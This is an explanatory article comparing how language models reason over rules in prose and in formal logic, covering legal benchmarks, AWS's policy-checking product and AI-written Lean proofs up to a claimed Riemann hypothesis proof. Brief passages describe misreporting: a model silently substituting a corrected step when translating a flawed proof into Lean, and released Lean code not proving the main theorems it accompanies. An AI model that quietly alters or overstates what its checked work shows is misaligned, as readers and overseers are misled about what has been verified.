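Neither prose nor Prolog was better overall. All three models did better in prose on the yes-or-no tax questions and better in Prolog on housing. Example programs made a very large difference for luggage, presumably because every luggage problem uses the same short policy, and an example shows how to write its fee rules. Tax cases draw on different provisions, so an example is less likely to contain the ones a new case needs.

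These scores are little guide to how models would do on ordinary cases, because Dou and colleagues selected the questions for difficulty. That is probably also why some scores are worse than guessing. Each selection has only 28 to 80 questions, and the margin of error for the smaller ones is often more than 15 points either way. The models are from 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since.

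Dou and colleagues examined the Prolog programs for cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 had failed on every attempt. In housing law, over 90% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. In questions about tax owed, the most common error was encoding the facts wrongly, such as someone's filing status. Most errors in the luggage cases were numerical, because the model had set up the calculation wrongly before Prolog correctly carried it out.

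Newer models still have trouble with large sets of rules. *RuleWeaver* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on scenarios with 200 rules. The stronger models gave better final answers, but their reasoning still matched the intended chain of rules poorly. Scores correlated much more strongly with avoiding irrelevant rules than with finding relevant ones. In RuleArena, which has far fewer rules, finding the relevant ones mattered most.

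Small tests of exceptions are easy to overinterpret. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests rules whose exceptions have exceptions. Early versions of the paper reported that GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort got 7 of 11 such cases right. When a rerun gave 11 out of 11, the researchers withdrew the earlier result and attributed it to a probable fault in their testing software.

### Checking a chatbot against company policy

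In 2024, Air Canada had to compensate a customer because its chatbot had given wrong advice. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a product meant to catch such errors. It translates a company's policy into logic once and then checks the chatbot's answers against that logic.

AWS gives the example of an airline that corrects the name on a ticket only if the customer asks by email within 24 hours of purchase. Suppose the airline's chatbot tells a customer who bought a ticket three days ago that they can correct the name by phone. A language model translates this answer into the policy's variables, such as the number of hours since purchase and whether the request came by email. A solver then shows that the answer contradicts the rule.

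According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the customer, here the airline, uploads a policy document, and the system drafts formal rules and variables from it, with a report linking each rule to the statements it came from. The customer reviews and edits the rules, tests them on sample questions and saves a fixed version for use. Since June 2026, the system can also suggest repairs when a test fails, but AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* says the customer must approve every change. The airline is therefore responsible for the interpretation, even if none of its staff wrote a formula.

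In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses. Its later announcement about policy repairs limits this figure to cases where the translation into logic is unambiguous. Customers also can't tell from the figure how many wrong answers the system would pass as correct.

AWS acknowledges other limits. The check covers only what the policy's variables can express. If a school accepts late homework with a doctor's note, and no variable records whether the note is genuine, the system may approve the statement "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". Documents with nested conditions or contradictions may not translate cleanly, which seriously limits the system's use on statutes. The system only reports its findings, so the airline has to decide whether to block or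 rewrite the chatbot's answer.

### Choosing an interpretation

One provision in SARA applies to a household that is a child's "principal place of abode" for more than half of the year. If Alice's daughter spends eight months at boarding school, a program that counts nights at home would not apply the provision. US tax practice generally treats time away at school as time at home, but this isn't in the provision's wording. Anyone who writes the rule in Prolog has to choose how to count that time, and the program will then apply that choice to every family, including families whose circumstances a court might see differently.

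The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the term "open texture" for the way legal language leaves some cases undecided. Legislators often want this, because they can't foresee every case. A formal version of a law can preserve some of this openness by treating the vague term as a fact for a person to enter. SARA's Prolog does this with residence, which the statutes don't define. But that person then has to decide where the daughter lives, and the proof won't show how they decided.

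A model that calculates Alice's tax from the statute's prose still has to either count the months at school or not, and it may do so differently the next time. Alice might see only the final amount. Any explanation the model gives may leave out the boarding school, and may not reflect how the model reached its answer. If the statute is written as a program, an auditor can find the line that determines whether those months count. Jurayj and colleagues consider this a reason to prefer Prolog even apart from accuracy.

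The benchmarks don't measure how well either approach handles a contested reading, because most of their answers come from a single formal version of the rules. Handwritten Prolog supplied SARA's tax amounts, and scripts supplied RuleArena's luggage fees and taxes. A model that took a different but defensible reading would be marked wrong. The immigration appeals come closer to contested law, because officials decided them by weighing several criteria. The three OpenAI reasoning models did somewhat better in prose on the hard appeals, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did far better in Prolog, but 28 cases are too few to show which approach is better.

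Formalizing a sentence can also reveal that it has more than one reading. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a system that translates each requirement for a medical device several times and uses a solver to compare the translations. If they disagree, the requirement may be ambiguous, and its writers can reword it before anyone builds the device. An airline or a library can do the same with its own rules, because it has the authority to decide what they mean. A company that sells tax software can't reword the tax code, so its program remains one reading of the law, which a court may reject.

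## Mathematical proofs in prose and in Lean

Mathematics is a good place to compare reasoning in prose with reasoning in formal logic, because mathematicians seldom disagree about what a term like "even number" means. In law, by contrast, a court and a taxpayer can disagree about what "abode" means. AI systems have used both prose and formal logic to settle open mathematical problems, including some of the most famous ones.

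### The same theorem twice

Most of the formal work uses Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. In prose, the proof takes two lines:

> If *a* and *b* are even, then *a* = *x* + *x* and *b* = *y* + *y* for some whole numbers *x* and *y*.
> So *a* + *b* = (*x* + *y*) + (*x* + *y*), which is even.

In Lean, the theorem and its proof look like this:

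```
theorem sum_of_evens (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨x, hx⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨y, hy⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨x + y, by omega⟩
```

The first line states the theorem. Its assumptions are that *a* and *b* are natural numbers (ℕ) and that both are even, and its conclusion follows the last colon. The next two lines introduce *x* and *y*. The final line gives *x* + *y* as half of the sum and leaves the arithmetic to an automatic procedure called omega. Lean would reject the proof if the final line gave *x* instead of *x* + *y*.

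Lean expands these lines into a much more detailed proof, which a small program called the kernel then checks. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that the kernel is the part users have to trust, because every proof must pass it. It doesn't matter whether a person, omega or a language model wrote the proof. In principle people could check the detailed proof by hand, but Hales (2026) points out in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that there are usually too many steps.

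The word "Even" comes from Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that experts have reviewed. Every team can use what earlier teams have added, so Lean becomes easier to use as more people use it, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

### From the Olympiad to open problems

AI systems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual competition for school students, went from writing formal proofs to writing proofs in prose within a year. In 2024, people translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand for AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that had learned to write proofs by reinforcement learning, with Lean checking its attempts. AlphaProof solved three of the five, and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. The slowest solution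 took about three days, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the students' time limits. Each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Nobody had to translate the problems into Lean, but people had to check the proofs, whereas Lean had checked AlphaProof's. The problems were different and the models much stronger, so the higher score doesn't show that prose is a better medium than Lean.

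Olympiad problems have known solutions, but in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model settled a question that had been open since 1946. It disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture that, among *n* points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than *n*. The Decoder (2026), in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the argument, so people could evidently follow it.

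### Hundreds of papers at once

Nine experts can check one proof, but on October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. (Counts differ slightly. Torres (2026) gives 377 results in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.) Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that OpenAI said it obtained most of the results by giving one prompt to one agent. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

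Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. It made progress on 372 of them, or roughly one in eleven. OpenAI counts 63% of those as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples. Most are general proofs, which usually take a longer argument.

A 199-page OpenAI paper is about the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all of its zeros, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, have real part 1/2. Mathematicians knew that the real parts of the nontrivial zeros lie between 0 and 1, but they could rule out only a narrowing sliver of that range. The paper proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The nontrivial zeros are symmetric about 1/2, so this also rules out real parts below 1/8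 for them.

Errors soon turned up elsewhere in the release. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within 24 hours, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By October 10 it had also repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics. That makes 17 papers out of 722, or about 2%, but the figure mostly reflects how little anyone had read after four days. The papers also depend on one another. One proves that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. This proof uses two other new results from the release, so an error in either could invalidate it.

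About 290 of the papers came with Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works on formal proof, examined what this code proves in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena. None of the three withdrawn papers, which Buzzard says shared a sign error, had Lean code. But for around 38 of the papers that did, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, while its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved these papers' main theorems, but a reader who saw a Lean file next to a paper could easily have assumed that it did.

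OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the problems. For the rest, outsiders can't tell whether the model worked entirely in prose or tested parts of its arguments in Lean.

### A right theorem with a different proof

Even if the Lean code proves the main theorem, the written proof can still be wrong. Suppose somebody wrote that the sum of two even numbers, *a* = 2*x* and *b* = 2*y*, is even because *a* + *b* = 2*xy*. The theorem is true, but the equation is wrong. A language model translating this proof into Lean could replace *xy* with *x* + *y* without flagging the change, and Lean would accept the result.

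*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) therefore distinguishes the goal of obtaining some Lean proof of a given statement, using the prose as a guide, from the goal of translating every definition, statement and argument faithfully. Lean can confirm that the statement has been proved, but not that the translation is faithful.

Their main example is OpenAI's proof, announced in September 2026, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up. The researchers found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still proved, and Hales includes a version of it in a list of formalized theorems. But Lean checked a different argument, so anyone studying the written one to learn why fluids can behave this way can't rely on that check.

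Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, which no algorithm can do. Like the complexity results about Horn rules, this result applies to a procedure that must work on every possible text, so it doesn't rule out a system that translates many texts correctly.

Some large translations have gone well. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic's agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September 2026, and that by November they could do it in 30 hours. But in May, a paper from Meta had claimed to formalize 26 textbooks, and the results were full of errors. The startup Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages. In the process it found 96 errors in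 47 published papers. Human readers had missed these errors, but all were minor and correctable, and the readers had evidently been right about the theorem.

### Seventeen million lines without a paper

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the language model Claude. The proof also covers the corresponding statement for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet *L*-functions. It consisted of 175,187 Lean files, with about 17 million lines, and the only prose was a four-page note.

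Many reports put the length of a written version at more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge explained three days later that this number was a joke, according to Le Fil IA's *« C’était une blague »* (2026).

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They checked it against four questions that Buzzard had published eight days earlier for judging Lean code, particularly AI-written code. A proof passes if its formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the theorem, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof doesn't rely on a bug in the kernel.

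#### Does the statement match?

As an example of how a statement can go wrong, Buzzard gives a short piece of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement is that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3. This is false because 0 is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The code still compiles, because Lean checks only that a statement makes sense, not that it is true or that it is what its author meant.

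Alpöge's proof used a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib:

```
∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0) (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
  s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, the Riemann hypothesis is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the trivial zeros (−2, −4, −6, ...), then the real part of *s* is 1/2. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the work that added a formal statement of the hypothesis to Lean's library, Mathlib. The statement was there more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof, and experts in both Lean and number theory had examined it.

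#### Does the code compile?

This can require a very large computer, even though it sounds trivial. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code within a day, and all obtained the same proof file.

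#### Does it prove that statement?

A library of 17 million lines could redefine the zeta function somewhere, by accident or on purpose, so that the final theorem only looks like the Riemann hypothesis. To rule this out, volunteers stated the hypothesis in a separate file that imported only Mathlib. Two programs then compared this statement with the theorem that Alpöge's code proves and found them identical.

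#### Does it exploit a bug?

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple procedure on whole numbers. Lean's official kernel accepted it because of a bug. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check certain expressions, which made it possible to prove a contradiction and therefore anything. A second checker, nanoda, also accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug in the version used. The developers fixed the kernel an hour after receiving a short example of the problem.

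The episode shows that a procedure that is sound on paper can be unsound as a program. The usual remedy is to run several independently written checkers, since a false proof would have to get past a different bug in each. Lean also now comes with con-leche, a checker with a formal proof of consistency, as de Moura explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). That proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. It does not rule out bugs in the compiler, so there is also a version in another programming language, called con-ron.

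Claude helped find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and also wrote con-leche, one of the programs that checked it, under Breitner's supervision. The official kernel and nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote, also accepted the proof, so the result does not depend solely on a checker that Claude wrote. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that by November 21 nanoda had checked all 1,484,729 declarations the theorems depend on without an error, and that the theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.

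Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that some of the slower checks were still running the day after the communities' statement. None of the checks rejected the proof, and a shorter version has since passed all six checkers that come with Lean.

### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

Lean played little visible part in the ideas behind the proof. Alpöge started from a method that S. A. Stepanov had used for a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis. The method depends on polynomials that vanish to high multiplicity, as *x*³ vanishes to multiplicity three at 0. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this multiplicity. Alpöge had an idea that worked in a toy problem and looked for a richer setting where it might also work. Claude then suggested imitating multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, constructions that carry highly symmetric functions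 from one setting to another. For a sum over primes up to *X*, the chain should have about √*X* links.

This is reasoning by analogy, and no proof checker can test whether an analogy is promising. It takes a person or a model with a great deal of mathematical knowledge to notice a resemblance before either side is precise. Alpöge's timeline covers about six weeks, from October 6 to November 16, and he says that Claude far outpaced him towards the end. The account is his own, so it is hard to say how much of the search depended on testing steps in Lean. But mathematicians put ideas like these into words and formulas long before anyone formalizes them.

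The process was also very different from OpenAI's, where one prompt usually had to be enough. Alpöge steered the work for months and chose the setting in which Claude made its suggestion. An earlier paper by Claude (2026) about the zeta function's zeros credits a person with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. The paper presents its argument in prose and puts the formal verification in an appendix.

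### Being sure without understanding

Before these tools existed, mathematicians mostly became sure of a proof by understanding it. This stops working when proofs get very long. When Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, twelve referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain. Hales and colleagues then spent more than a decade producing a formal proof.

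On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had tried to prove the same hypothesis without AI. Another mathematician had already been reading it for months. According to Torres, Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. So although an expert had studied Masullo's draft, mathematicians could be less sure of it than of the 17 million lines that nobody had read.

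But they didn't know why the hypothesis was true. Maier observes that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole proof at the time. It took little time to shorten the proof and is taking longer to put it into words:

| Date | Version | Length | Complete proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 20 | Original Lean code | About 17 million lines | Yes |
| November 22 | Rubinstein's prose guide, zeta function only | 265 pages | No |
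| November 25 | Shortened Lean code, readable edition | About 300,000 lines | Yes |
| November 25 | Shortened Lean code, compact edition | About 76,000 lines | Yes |

Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic produced the shortened code with Claude, and it proves the same five theorems in less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein wrote the prose guide with help from three AI systems. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen further statements in classical terms, but doesn't fully prove any of them.

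A formal proof helps somewhat with understanding, because a reader who can't follow a step knows that it is at least valid. Sernau's team could also cut almost everything and have Lean confirm that the theorems still held, which would be reckless with a proof in prose. But checking doesn't identify which of the remaining 76,000 lines contain the main ideas. Torres quotes Scott Aaronson, who expects that distilling them will take years.

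Formal representations used to serve for stating claims precisely, drawing conclusions and checking them. Lean has become essential for checking, and it is also the best way to state a theorem precisely, as long as the definitions exist. Language models have largely taken over drawing conclusions. In the October release, they reasoned in prose well enough that readers at first found errors in only a few papers, though mathematicians would still like machine-checked versions of the rest.

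### Why a library's rules are not like a theorem

In any simple case, a system able to prove the Riemann hypothesis could probably work out who may borrow maps. But the mathematical results are weaker evidence about ordinary text than they seem.

Mathlib made it possible to state the Riemann hypothesis in two lines. Even within mathematics, though, formal statements are harder to trust where the library has gaps. Mathlib still lacks most of the definitions needed for the classification of finite simple groups, so Axiom's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest ones. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needed more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

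Most everyday subjects have nothing like Mathlib. Nobody has written a definition of "map", "member" or "abode" that every library and tax office accepts, and a definition that suits one set of rules could be wrong for another. Models often make mistakes in defining such terms, as the experiments on translating text for solvers showed. A new regulation can also invalidate an earlier conclusion, such as that Rosa may borrow maps, whereas a new theorem in Mathlib does not invalidate the old ones.

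Mathematicians can also tolerate a high failure rate. OpenAI's model made no publishable progress on about nine out of ten problems it tried, yet the release was an extraordinary success. A tax office can't choose only the returns that suit its software, and it would be useless if it could settle only one in ten.

Finally, a wrongly formalized mathematical statement is often false, and then no proof of it will pass the kernel. That would have happened with Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It is also why Buzzard thinks the best evidence that Axiom stated the classification correctly is that Axiom proved it. If the list had left out one of the groups, the theorem would have been false. But a wrongly formalized borrowing rule can still yield valid proofs. If a model writes that only teachers may borrow maps, the formula is consistent, so the solver runs without error and proves the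 wrong answer for every reader who doesn't teach.
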